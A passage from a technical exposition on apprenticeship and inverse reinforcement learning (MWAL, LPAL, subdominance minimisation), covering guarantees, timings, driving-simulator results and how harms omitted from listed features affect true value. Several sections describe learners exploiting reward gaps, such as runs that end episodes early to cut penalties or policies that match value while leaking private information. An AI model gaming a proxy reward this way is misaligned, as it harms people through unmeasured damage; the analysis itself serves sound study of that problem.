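The second line contains the *Bellman flow constraints*, which require the discounted visits to a state to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Without them, the program could return a solution in which the apprentice spends all its time in the best state without ever travelling to it. Syed and colleagues prove that every x satisfying these constraints is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Every stationary policy's occupancy measure also satisfies them, so the program searches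 all such policies without listing any.

For the cart, which has one state and one decision, the flow constraints reduce to the requirement that the shares add up to 1:

maximise g, subject to

- g ≤ 0.4x_A + 0.9x_B + 0.3x_C − 0.44 (speed)
- g ≤ 0.4x_A + 0.3x_B + 0.9x_C − 0.44 (load)
- x_A + x_B + x_C = 1, and no share is negative.

Adding the first two lines and using the third gives g ≤ 0.16 − 0.2x_A. The best choice is x_A = 0, and g reaches 0.16 only if the two leads are equal, so x_B = x_C = ½. If the cart made the same choice repeatedly with γ = 0.9, the flow constraint would be x_A + x_B + x_C = 1 + 0.9(x_A + x_B + x_C), making the visits total 10 and the gain 1.6.

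As before, the policy takes action a in state s with probability x(s,a) divided by the total over all actions in s. In a state that the apprentice never reaches, this total is zero, so the program doesn't determine an action. The designer has to specify one, because the apprentice could reach that state if the model is slightly wrong.

Most solvers also return a multiplier for each constraint. The multipliers on the feature lines are the opponent's worst-case weights. They are nonnegative and add up to 1, and for the cart they are ½ and ½. Junca and Leiva describe the corresponding dual program, which Angeliki Kamoutsi and colleagues derived in 2021. The unknowns in the dual program are a cost function from the class and a value function.

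LPAL's guarantee has the same form as MWAL's, without a term for the number of rounds. If the estimate of each of the demonstrator's feature expectations is accurate to within ε, then the apprentice's policy π_A satisfies V(π_A) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − 2ε. The gain the solver reports can overstate the real gain by up to ε. Suppose a demonstrator always takes route C, so no gain is possible, but noisy recordings put both averages 0.02 too low. The program then reports a gain of 0.02.

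### A mixture or a single policy

MWAL mixes whole policies, so the agent draws one at the start and keeps to it. LPAL works with occupancy measures, so it returns one stationary policy that may randomise at each step. An average of occupancy measures still satisfies the flow constraints and is therefore the occupancy measure of a single stationary policy. Syed and colleagues use this fact to convert any mixture into a stationary policy of the same value. They average the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture, then divide by state totals as before.

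Averaging the action probabilities would give the wrong stationary policy. Suppose a car starts in the right lane, and a mixture gives equal probability to two policies, one that stays there for good and one that moves left at once and stays left. With γ = 0.9, the first policy has 10 discounted visits to the right lane and the second has 1, an average of 5.5. The mixture moves left 0.5 times on average, so the equivalent stationary policy moves left with probability 0.5/5.5, or about 9%, at each step in the right lane. A policy that moved left with probability 50% at each step would have only about 1.8 discounted visits to the right lane rather than 5.5.

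The mixture and the stationary policy have the same expected totals, but each trip under the mixture is almost entirely in one lane, while most trips under the stationary policy include both lanes.

Syed and Schapire remark that if a designer wants a single stationary policy, at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy the guarantee alone. This is true, but which policy does so depends on the unknown weights. In the cart example, if only speed matters, route B alone satisfies the guarantee, while route C alone falls 0.14 short of the demonstrator. A designer who drew one policy and installed it permanently would be guessing the weights, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary. The designer can avoid this by converting the whole mixture into one stationary policy.

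### Running times and ties

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL against three variants of MWAL on an ordinary desktop computer in 2008. MWAL-VI and MWAL-PI find each round's policy by value iteration and policy iteration. MWAL-Dual solves a linear program in every round, which yields occupancy measures and therefore a stationary policy at the end. The tests used square grids in which each move had a 30% chance of landing the apprentice in a random square. The reward depended on which of 64 regions the apprentice was in, with one feature per region. The times are in seconds, averaged over ten trials.

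| Grid | MWAL-VI | MWAL-PI | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 6.43 | 5.78 | 46.99 | 1.46 |
| 64 × 64 | 114.12 | 85.26 | 3,651.70 | 30.52 |
| 128 × 128 | 406.24 | 307.58 | 4,952.74 | 80.21 |
| 256 × 256 | 1,873.93 | 1,469.56 | 29,988.85 | 588.60 |

On the largest grid, LPAL took about 589 seconds and the fastest MWAL variant took about 1,470. Syed and colleagues claim a speed-up of up to two orders of magnitude, but LPAL is that much faster than MWAL-PI only when there are many features. On a 48-by-48 grid, going from 64 regions to 2,304 raised MWAL-PI's time from 35 seconds to 1,402, because MWAL evaluates every feature in every round, while LPAL's time rose from 8.6 seconds to 11.1. MWAL-Dual was the slowest in most tests, probably because of the time spent starting the solver in every round.

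The standard worst-case estimate for a linear program with n variables and constraints is on the order of n^3.5 steps. For the largest grid that would be around 10^19 steps, which no desktop computer could finish in ten minutes, so the estimate is a poor guide to running time in practice. In every timing trial, the demonstrator was optimal for a reward in the class, which makes v* zero, and the clock stopped when the apprentice reached 95% of the demonstrator's value. The timings therefore measure how quickly each method nearly equals a good demonstrator, and the ratio between the methods' running times may be different for a designer who wants an accurate positive v*.

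The two algorithms can also return different policies when several achieve v*. In the cart's game with speed, load and minus load as features, LPAL may return anything from the demonstrator's mixture to the one with 23 runs in 30 on route B. MWAL never uses route A, because it builds its mixture only from policies that are best for some positive weights, and B or C always beats A. With enough rounds it approaches 23 runs in 30 on B and 7 on C, which is good if speed matters but bad if route B has a hazard that the features miss.

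Syed and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a driving simulator, where MWAL's policies scored higher than LPAL's under randomly chosen weights. They suggest that LPAL breaks ties poorly. A designer can easily control how ties are broken by solving for v*, then solving a second program that requires every lead to be at least v* and chooses among those policies by some other criterion.

### Running without a demonstrator

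Either algorithm also works without a demonstrator, with μ̂_E set to zero. For MWAL, Syed and Schapire prove that V(ψ) ≥ v* − ε, where v* is now max over π of min over w of w·μ(π). The bound on the number of rounds has the same form. The requirement on trips and the ε_H term both disappear, since there are no recordings to cut short. For the cart, v* becomes 0.6. This floor on the apprentice's value can be negative if the features are negative.

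Without a demonstrator, the solution depends on the zero point of each feature. Suppose the load sensor reads 0.2 too high on every route. With a demonstrator, the error appears in both sets of averages and cancels. Without one, load seems to need less attention, and the solution moves from half B and half C to two-thirds B and one-third C. Even a bad demonstrator therefore provides a reference level for measuring each feature.

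### Learning without a model of the environment

Both algorithms need to know where each action leads. When the transition probabilities are unknown, Syed and Schapire estimate them from recordings of the demonstrator. They keep estimates only for the state-action pairs that the demonstrator visited often, and treat every other pair as leading to an artificial "dead state" with no good outcomes. MWAL then runs on this pessimistic model. They show that, with enough recordings, the substitution adds only an error of order ε to the bound.

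The required number of trips has a leading factor of |S|³|A|/(8ε³), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For a 16-by-16 grid with four actions and ε = 1, that factor alone is over 8 million.

In the pessimistic model, the dead state also rules out improvements that depend on unfamiliar actions, although the apprentice can still come close to the demonstrator's value by doing what the demonstrator often did. So v* is the value of the game in this restricted model. For example, the demonstrator who takes route A in 80% of runs and C in 20% never uses B. If the designer knows where B leads, the guaranteed gain is 0.16. If the model instead sends B to the dead state, the best remaining policy is the demonstrator's own mixture, and the gain is zero.

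Recent work usually lets the learner try actions in the environment. In *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025), the learner keeps a set of transition models that fit the data almost as well as the best one, and in each round chooses the policy and model that together have the highest predicted reward. This optimism has the opposite effect to a dead state, because it sends the learner towards places it knows little about. The method needs far fewer assumptions about what the recordings cover, but the learner has to take unfamiliar actions for real, before anyone knows what harm they do. Much as in MWAL, a no-regret algorithm picks the rewards, and the output is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds.

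### Solvers and rates in 2025 and 2026

Traditional solvers, which use the simplex method or interior-point methods, are enough for LPAL on small and medium-sized problems, and *D-PDLP* (2026) describes them as highly effective at that scale. For very large programs, the main alternative is PDLP, which repeatedly adjusts the variables and constraint multipliers in simple steps and so suits graphics processors. *cuPDLPx* (2025) is a publicly available version, and its documentation mentions applications with billions of variables and constraints. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) reports strong results from such methods, though specialists long doubted that they could give accurate answers. Accuracy matters here when v* is small, because if a solver satisfies the constraints only to within 0.01, its result can't show whether the gain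 is 0.005 or zero.

Until November 2026, the guarantees for linear programming were weakly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the data (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Syed and colleagues had mentioned this dependence in a footnote. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that on 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes the dependence. This improves LPAL's worst-case guarantee but is no reason to change solvers yet. The guarantee for MWAL-PI has also improved. In 2008 nobody had a polynomial bound for policy iteration, but Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2011 proof by Yinyu Ye that it runs in strongly polynomial time on discounted problems.

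MWAL's convergence rate is harder to improve. Zahavy and colleagues point out that methods built on no-regret algorithms need on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Their alternative needs only on the order of log(1/ε), because it can take weight away from poor policies found early, which MWAL keeps in its mixture permanently. But the alternative minimises the distance to the demonstrator's feature expectations, so it learns to match the demonstrator faster but loses MWAL's ability to do better.

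Junca and Leiva keep the one-sided class and solve a version of the game that adds a penalty for departing from a prior guess but is otherwise the same. They use stochastic mirror descent, a relative of multiplicative weights. Because it works from sampled transitions, their method is a natural candidate when a designer has a simulator but can't write out the full transition table.

The error also depends on the number of demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) describes Syed and Schapire's rate as slow because the error falls as 1/√n with n recorded trips, so halving it takes four times as many trips. The paper proves a rate of 1/n for a related method, which rewards the learner for acting randomly. However, it measures error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's trips and the demonstrator's, which behaves like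 a squared distance. A divergence of order 1/n by itself guarantees only a difference in value of order 1/√n, so the two rates are closer than they look. The related method also allows weights of either sign, so its faster rate applies to imitating the demonstrator and does not guarantee doing better than the demonstrator.

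## Judging the measured gains over demonstrators

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a driving simulator when they published it in 2007, and Syed and colleagues compared it with LPAL in a similar simulator a year later. In both tests the apprentices outscored their demonstrators, sometimes by a wide margin. But in four of the five trials that had a demonstrator, the guaranteed gain v* was zero, so the improvement came from how the algorithm chose among policies with the same guarantee. Every score in both tests was based on the same three features, which the designers had listed.

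### The 2007 driving test

The car drove through randomly generated traffic on a three-lane highway, and the features were the collision, off-road and speed ones described earlier. Syed and Schapire ran MWAL and a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching on two demonstrators. The "fast" demonstrator drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" one drove at the lowest speed and tried to hit cars and leave the road. They also ran MWAL without a demonstrator.

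| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, from the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
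| MWAL, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching copied both demonstrators, including their crashes. MWAL did better than the bad demonstrator on all three features, so v* was positive and the theorem guaranteed some gain.

The fast demonstrator always drove at top speed and stayed on the road, so its totals on two of the three features were already as high as they can be. No policy can beat it on those two, so v* is zero, and the theorem guaranteed only that the apprentice would do about as well as the demonstrator. The apprentice cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. This is an improvement under any reward in the class that gives collisions some weight, but v* doesn't measure that improvement.

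The improved apprentice still hit another car every two seconds. It could have avoided collisions altogether by driving at medium speed, as the apprentice with no demonstrator did. But it would then have scored lower than the demonstrator on speed, and the reward class includes a reward that depends on speed alone. A designer who cared mostly about collisions would have got a better apprentice by discarding the fast demonstrator's recordings.

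### Three specialists and 10,000 sets of weights

For the 2008 test, Syed and colleagues designed three demonstrators, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two. They trained MWAL and LPAL on each demonstrator, then averaged the demonstrators' and algorithms' scores over 10,000 random sets of weights.

| Demonstrator | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second | Demonstrator's score | LPAL's score | MWAL's score |
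|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fast" | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| "Avoid" | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| "Road" | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both algorithms beat all three demonstrators, and MWAL beat LPAL each time. When the reward depended only on the feature at which the demonstrator excelled, the demonstrator and both apprentices had identical scores, 10 for speed and 5 for each of the other two. Because each demonstrator was optimal for a reward in the class, v* was zero in all three trials. The guarantee, which was the same for MWAL and LPAL, therefore did not include any gain over the demonstrator, so it does not explain the differences in the table.

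They come from ties. The "avoid" demonstrator never collides, so no policy can beat it on collisions, and no policy's smallest lead can be above zero. A policy reaches zero if it never collides, drives at least as fast as the demonstrator and stays on the road at least as much. The demonstrator's own slow driving on the grass is one such policy, and driving on the road at medium speed is another. LPAL maximises only the smallest lead, which is zero for both, so the solver may return either or something in between.

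As in the cart's game, MWAL is more selective, because each policy in its mixture is best for some set of positive weights. Such a policy won't drive slowly on the grass if it can drive faster on the road without colliding. Syed and colleagues suspect that a stronger guarantee could be proved for MWAL, and they recommend MWAL over LPAL when the demonstrator may be far from optimal.

The 2007 trial with no demonstrator also had a tie, between driving slowly and driving at medium speed. A car that never collides and never leaves the road scores ½ per step on each of those features, which is the maximum, and the speed feature is ½ even at the lowest speed. The smallest of the three totals is therefore the same at both speeds, and MWAL chose the higher one only because its weights were positive.

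Breaking ties this way moves the apprentice's behavior further from the demonstrator's than reaching v* requires. If the "avoid" demonstrator had kept to the grass for a reason the features didn't record, MWAL would have discarded that caution, though LPAL might have preserved some of it by accident.

### Scores made from the listed features

The scale of the 2008 scores has to be inferred. With γ = 0.9, the total for speed is at most 10 and the totals for the other two features are at most 5 each. If the random weights added up to 1 and averaged ⅓ each, no driver could average more than 20/3, or about 6.67. The reported scores are higher, so the weights must have been larger. The scores fit weights that average ½ each. With those weights, a car that drives at medium speed, never collides and never leaves the road would score (7.5 + 5 + 5)/2 = 8.75. MWAL scored 8.76 after learning from the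 "avoid" demonstrator, who never collides.

A perfect drive scores 10 on this scale, so MWAL's 9.83 is close to the maximum. The apprentice that earned it learned from the "fast" demonstrator and kept to top speed, which gave it the full 10 for speed. It must have collected about 9.66 of the 10 points available on the other two features together. If it lost the missing 0.34 to collisions, it was touching another car about 7% of the time. It still scored more than a point higher than the apprentice that never collided.

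Few people would rank the two cars that way. The ranking comes from random weights that treat speed and collisions as equally important on average, and from feature scales on which spending a whole trip in contact with another car lowers the score as much as driving the whole trip at the lowest speed instead of the highest. Scoring over many weights avoids choosing a single trade-off, but choosing the distribution of weights still requires a judgment about trade-offs.

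A more serious limitation is that neither driving test can detect harms its features omit. The 2007 table reports speed, collisions and off-roads, and the 2008 scores are weighted sums of the same three features. Suppose the MWAL apprentice halved its collisions at top speed by swerving between lanes at the last moment. Passengers would be thrown about and other drivers might brake hard or crash into each other, but neither table would record these harms. The scores can still reveal a faulty solver, a poor estimate of the demonstrator's feature expectations or careless tie-breaking.

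Syed and Schapire published videos of their 2007 experiments. Watching the videos was the only check on the apprentices that didn't depend on the feature list, because a viewer could notice swerving even though no feature measured it.

### Beating every demonstration

Both driving tests compared the apprentice with a demonstrator's average, which can be easy to beat when the quality of the demonstrations varies widely. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, point out that a learner may even give up performance relative to the good demonstrations to improve on the average. They aim instead for behaviour that is at least as good as every demonstration on every feature.

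Their features are costs with unknown but nonnegative weights, which is the known-signs assumption with the direction reversed. A run ξ *Pareto dominates* the demonstration ξ̃ if f_k(ξ) ≤ f_k(ξ̃) for every k, where f_k(ξ) is the total of cost k in ξ. They prove in their first theorem that if the learner's run Pareto dominates the demonstration, it costs no more than the demonstration under any nonnegative weights. The weights can differ between demonstrations, so the result covers a person who is in a hurry one day and careful the next.

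Often no single behaviour dominates all the demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimise the *subdominance*, which measures how far a run is from dominating a demonstration by a margin:

subdom(ξ, ξ̃) = Σ over k of max(0, α_k (f_k(ξ) − f_k(ξ̃)) + 1).

The slope α_k sets how much a shortfall on cost k matters, and the learner fits the slopes to the data. Cost k adds nothing to the sum once the learner beats the demonstration on it by at least 1/α_k.

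The cart from the earlier example shows how this works. Let the two costs be 1 minus speed and 1 minus load, and set both slopes to 10. Route A then costs (0.6, 0.6) and route B costs (0.1, 0.7). Compare a run on B with a demonstration on A:

- speed: 10 × (0.1 − 0.6) + 1 = −4, which counts as 0
- load: 10 × (0.7 − 0.6) + 1 = 2

The subdominance is 2. The large lead on speed doesn't compensate for the small deficit on load, because the demonstrator might have cared only about load. An exact copy of the demonstration would also score 2, one for speed and one for load, because it has no margin on either.

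This is closely related to the game that MWAL solves. Ziebart and colleagues prove that, without the margin, the subdominance equals the largest extra cost an opponent can impose by choosing each weight w_k between 0 and α_k. The opponent puts full weight on every cost where the learner does worse than the demonstrator and none where it does better. MWAL's opponent instead concentrates its weight on the single worst feature.

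A further theorem gives a lower bound on the share of new demonstrations the learner will dominate on average, assuming they come from the same population as the training demonstrations. A training demonstration is called a support demonstration, by analogy with support vector machines, if the learner fails to beat it by the full margin on at least one cost. If 50 of 200 training demonstrations are support demonstrations, the learner should dominate at least 1 − 50/200 = 75% of new demonstrations on average.

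Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on moving a computer cursor to a circular target. Twenty people each did this 300 times. The six costs were the sums of squared position, velocity and acceleration, measured along the line to the target and across it. The learned behaviour dominated 78% of the test demonstrations. A standard method, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, dominated 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed slow demonstrations from its training data.

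"Superhuman" here means only that the behaviour dominates a human demonstration on the six costs used in training. The targets had a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, but none of the costs depends on the radius. A person who stops near the edge of a large circle has completed the task, yet still accumulates squared distance from its centre. Part of the 78% may therefore reflect precision that the task didn't require. The score would also omit anything else people cared about, such as wrist strain.

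### A test with an independent score

MinSubFI, a 2025 method from Shah and colleagues, extends this approach to harder control problems. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning, with the negative of the subdominance as the reward. They tested it on balancing a pole on a cart, landing a simulated lunar lander and moving three simulated robots (a hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah"). Each task had 100 demonstrations from a deliberately mediocre program. The lander task also had a set of demonstrations from people using a game controller.

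The MinSubFI paper proves that a run with zero subdominance is acceptable to the demonstrator if the demonstrator judges by nonnegative weights on the listed costs. It reports acceptability as a ratio: how often the learner's runs dominate a demonstration, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration dominates another. A ratio of 2 could therefore mean 10% against a baseline of 5%, or 80% against 40%. The main version of MinSubFI had ratios of 2.64 for the pole, 1.03 for the lander, 1.63 for the hopper, 1.93 for the half-cheetah and 1.44 for the walker.

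Unlike the earlier tests, this one had a second score, each simulator's own reward, which Shah and colleagues call the true return. They chose costs that would not reveal it. For the pole, the true return is the number of steps before it falls, while the costs are the squares of the cart's position and velocity and of the pole's angle and angular velocity. An apprentice can therefore do well on the listed costs and badly on the true return.

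MinSubFI's main version passed this test, with a higher average return than the demonstrations on all five tasks. For example, it averaged 268 against 113 on the lander task and 1,688 against 891 on the walker task. With human demonstrations of the lander task, its lead was much smaller, at 193 against 173, and the method's other versions scored between 6 and −487.

Other results, in the table below, show how far acceptability and true return can diverge. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. T-REX learns a cost function from demonstrations ranked by quality, and this version uses the listed costs.

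| Task | Method | Acceptability ratio | True return | Demonstrations' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | MinSubFI with learned costs | 2.24 | −269 | 113 |
| Hopper | GAIL | 6.40 | 601 | 858 |
| Walker | Behavioural cloning | 8.73 | 526 | 891 |
| Hopper | T-REX with the listed costs | 0.00 | 2,657 | 858 |

The first row is the most worrying because this version of MinSubFI had the highest acceptability ratio of any method on the lander but a far lower return than the demonstrations. It learned its own costs from judgements about which demonstrations were acceptable, and Shah and colleagues measured its acceptability on the original, hand-written costs. Those six costs are the squares of the lander's position, velocity, angle and angular velocity, and none records a crash. Because the ratio doesn't give the underlying rate, many of the low returns may come from runs that didn't dominate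 any demonstration. Still, anyone choosing a method for the lander from the acceptability scores alone would have picked this one.

The last row shows the opposite error. T-REX had the highest return of any method on the hopper but an acceptability ratio of zero. It was probably worse than the demonstrations on at least one cost that has little effect on the true return.

Shah and colleagues also describe a case in which the learner fails even though every sign is right. Suppose each step gives a reward of −10 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 0.

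| Run | Steps charged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration that reaches the goal | 4 | 40 |
| Slower run that reaches the goal | 6 | 60 |
| Run that fails early | 3 | 30 |

The failed run dominates the demonstration, so it is acceptable under the theorem. Fewer penalized steps are better when other things are equal, but this run failed, and failure isn't on the list. Some learners that started from random behaviour did discover that ending an episode early reduced their penalties. The researchers corrected this by adding penalties to short runs for the missing steps, which they could do because they had noticed the problem.

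MWAL and LPAL avoid this problem when the environment never ends, because every policy then has the same discounted number of steps. The problem could return if a designer models a crash as the end of the episode. For instance, if all the features are negative, crashing immediately would give the highest totals.

An independent score can reveal an omission only if it measures what was omitted. The hopper's true return depends on its forward speed and on whether its joints are in a healthy position. Damage to the floor would lower neither the return nor the acceptability ratio.

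### Answers from language models

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reward-class assumption to language models. The learner sees questions, each paired with one good answer, and must then answer new questions. Many different answers may be equally good, as with a proof or a computer program. The learner never sees an answer's score, but it knows a finite class of candidate reward functions, each of which scores every answer between 0 and 1, and assumes that the true one is among them.

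Language models usually learn from such examples by maximum likelihood, which adjusts the model to make the demonstrated answers as probable as possible. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail even with two candidate rewards and two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the first candidate only 0 is correct, while under the second both answers are. If the first is true, every demonstration is 0, which is consistent with both candidates. A model fitted by maximum likelihood over all the policies that are optimal for some candidate may then wrongly answer 1 to any question outside the demonstrations.

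Their own method hedges across the candidates, much as MWAL does across features. Each candidate starts with a weight of 1. When rewards are simply right or wrong and the demonstrator is always right, the learner handles each question as follows:

1. Give the answer with the largest total weight of candidates that count it as correct.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of any candidate that counts it as wrong to zero.
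3. Double the weight of any remaining candidate that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

In the two-candidate example, 0 has a total weight of 2 and 1 has a total weight of 1, so the learner answers 0 from the start. In general, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidates, because the total weight starts at N and never rises, while the true candidate's weight doubles with every mistake. After M mistakes that weight is 2^M, which can't exceed N.

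If questions are drawn at random and the demonstrator is perfect, the bound requires about 3,100 demonstrations to come within 0.05 of the demonstrator's value with 95% confidence when there are 1,000 candidates, and about 5,300 when there are a million. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the number can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall (0.05 in this example).

Joshi and colleagues aim only to match the demonstrator's value, but their reward class would also allow a policy to exceed it. They show that the class fits Syed and Schapire's framework if each candidate reward becomes one feature. More of such a feature is better by definition, so v* can be positive whenever some policy beats the demonstrator under every candidate. However, their theorems have no v* term and they report no experiments, so their work is not evidence that a language model can beat its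 demonstrators. A direct implementation would also have to store a weight for every candidate, which could mean 2^(32N) weights for a reward model with N 32-bit parameters.

A learner can match the demonstrator's value without copying the demonstrator. Joshi and colleagues give the extreme case of a class with a single reward under which every answer is correct. The learner then needs no demonstrations and can give any answer. If, for example, the demonstrator avoided answers that leak private information but the reward didn't account for leaks, nothing would lead the learner to avoid them. Even if it leaked information, it would still match the demonstrator's value exactly, because the theorem measures value by a reward in the class.

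*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that the 1/ε² requirement for imperfect demonstrators can't be improved in general if the learner returns only one answer per question. Suppose the demonstrator gives the right one of two answers only slightly more than half the time. Working out which answer is right takes many examples, but a learner allowed to return both needs none. If the learner can return two or more answers per question, the requirement falls to order 1/ε, whatever the demonstrator's quality.

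The benchmark is again the demonstrator's value under a known class, and the score counts only the best of the returned answers. A useless or dangerous second answer does not lower the learner's score, even if the reward penalises the danger. In practice somebody has to choose among the answers, and the score is accurate only if they always choose the best one.

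## Calculating what an omitted harm costs

Scores built from the listed features can't show a harm outside the list. But anyone who can name such a harm and put a size on it can calculate what it does to the apprentice's true value. Suppose the true reward is

R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) − h(s,a),

where the weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, as before, and h(s,a) is the omitted harm from taking action a in state s. As Syed and colleagues showed, the value of a policy under any reward is the sum of the reward times the occupancy measure. With x for the apprentice's occupancy measure and x_E for the demonstrator's, the difference between their true values is

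V(π) − V(π_E) = w·[μ(π) − μ_E] − Σ h(s,a)[x(s,a) − x_E(s,a)].

The first term is the *listed part*, which the theory guarantees is at least v*. The sum after the minus sign is the *omitted part*, the rise in harm when the apprentice replaces the demonstrator, and the theory puts no limit on it. Junca and Leiva state the guarantee for the true cost, but they assume that the true cost belongs to the class, which makes the omitted part zero.

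Each term in the omitted part multiplies the size of a harm by the change in how often it occurs, so even a large harm adds nothing if it occurs exactly as often under the apprentice as under the demonstrator. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) reports a consistent experimental result for a method that infers another agent's reward. Fixing three weights at 1, when the true values were 8, 3 and 8, barely reduced performance. The researchers had chosen the three features that the observed behaviour exercised least, which the method was already discounting.

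### Three learners and four routes

An apprentice that copies the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly has x = x_E, so the omitted part is zero whatever the harm. The apprentice causes the same amount of harm as the demonstrator.

Feature matching eliminates the part of the reward difference between learner and demonstrator that comes from the listed features, but it does not constrain the part that comes from omitted ones. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) restates the usual guarantee for feature matching, which holds only if the listed features include everything the true reward depends on.

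When the cart also has the fourth route, D, the demonstrator still takes A in 80% of runs, B in 10% and C in 10%. A feature matcher could take A in 80% and D in 20%, while a maximin learner, which solves Syed and Schapire's game, could take B in 50% and C in 50%. Suppose one of the routes has a hazard that causes an average harm of H each time the cart uses it. The table gives the change in average harm compared with the demonstrator.

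| Hazard on | Exact copy | Feature matcher (A and D) | Maximin learner (B and C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 0 | 0 | −0.8H |
| Route B | 0 | −0.1H | +0.4H |
| Route C | 0 | −0.1H | +0.4H |
| Route D | 0 | +0.2H | 0 |

The omitted harm can therefore fall as well as rise. If the hazard is on route A, the maximin learner avoids it entirely, and the learner's true gain is 0.16 + 0.8H.

But a capable demonstrator makes some rows of the table much more likely than others. Suppose the demonstrator's policy is the best possible under the true reward, which includes the harm. No apprentice can then have a higher true value, so the listed gain can't be larger than the rise in harm. Since the listed gain is guaranteed to be at least v*, the harm must also rise by at least v*.

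If the demonstrator falls short of the true optimum by δ, the same argument shows that harm rises by at least v* − δ. Harm can fall only if δ exceeds v*, the apprentice's guaranteed gain. This is possible for a tired driver or someone steering a robot arm with a poor joystick, but less plausible for an experienced operator who avoids a route that scores well under the reward class.

The maximin objective favours any action that raises the apprentice's smallest lead over the demonstrator, including one the demonstrator avoided because of a harm the reward class omits. The apprentice can therefore gain by accepting such a harm when doing so increases the listed features. Feature matching gives it no incentive either to accept or to avoid the harm.

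### A hazard on route B

Take the original three routes and put the hazard on B. The apprentice uses B in 50% of runs and the demonstrator in 10%, so the apprentice meets the hazard 0.4 times more per run. Its lead is 0.16 on both speed and load, which makes the listed part 0.16 for any weights. The true change is

0.16 − 0.4H.

This is zero when H = 0.4, the value of a whole run on route A. When H = 10, it is −3.84, a loss 24 times as large as the guaranteed gain.

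H is an average, so it can be large even if the harm is rare. An accident that happens on one B run in a thousand, with a harm of 10,000, gives H = 10. In a trial of 200 runs, about 100 of them on B, the chance of seeing no accident is about 90%.

The designer could instead list the harm, as a third feature that is −1 on route B and 0 on the other two. The demonstrator's average on it is −0.1. The guaranteed gain is then zero, and the following weights prove it. Give speed, load and the harm feature weights in the ratio 5 : 1 : 2.4. Before dividing by 8.4 to make the weights add up to 1, the routes are worth

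- A: 5 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.4
- B: 5 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 − 2.4 = 2.4
- C: 5 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.4

Every route has the same value under these weights, so every policy does too. No policy can beat the demonstrator, which means v* = 0.

The same weights show that the demonstrator's mixture is the only solution. For any policy, the weighted average of its three leads is zero. All three weights are positive, so if one lead is above zero, another must be below zero. If a policy's smallest lead is zero, then all three are zero, and the policy matches the demonstrator on every feature. Matching the harm feature fixes B at 10%, and matching speed then fixes A at 80% and C at 10%.

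The whole gain of 0.16 came from leaving the harm off the list. If the harm is listed, at least one standard in the class no longer makes the demonstrator look wasteful. The demonstrator's behaviour is optimal if speed matters five times as much as load and each B run does 0.4 of harm. The apprentice's true gain also disappears at that level of harm.

A designer who listed an imaginary harm on route B would also get v* = 0, and would give up a real gain of 0.16, so this result doesn't prove that route B is hazardous. The gain disappears because the size of the harm is uncertain, and the new class allows it to be anything from negligible to overwhelming. If the designer knew that H was exactly 10, and subtracted 10 from both speed and load on route B, the demonstrator's averages would both be −0.56. Taking route A every time would then guarantee a gain of 0.96, mostly by ending the demonstrator's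 occasional use of B.

The size of a harm still matters for the algorithm when the reward class includes it. Fitting a harm of size H into a class whose weights add up to 1 requires dividing the true reward by 1 + H. Any error allowance in the theorem is then multiplied by 1 + H when converted back to the original scale. With H = 10, an allowance of 0.1 becomes 1.1.

### Copies that are nearly exact

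Copying the demonstrator exactly would avoid any omitted harm that the demonstrator avoided, but learners only copy approximately. If the demonstrator never enters a harmful state but an imitator enters it once in 10,000 runs, and each entry does a million units of harm, the imitator does an average of 100 units of harm per run.

*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) gives a general bound on the difference between the imitator's and the demonstrator's total costs. Over T steps, the difference is at most 2εT times the largest cost of any state, where ε is half the total absolute difference between their average state-action distributions over those steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.2 if the largest cost is 1, but 2,000 if it is 10,000.

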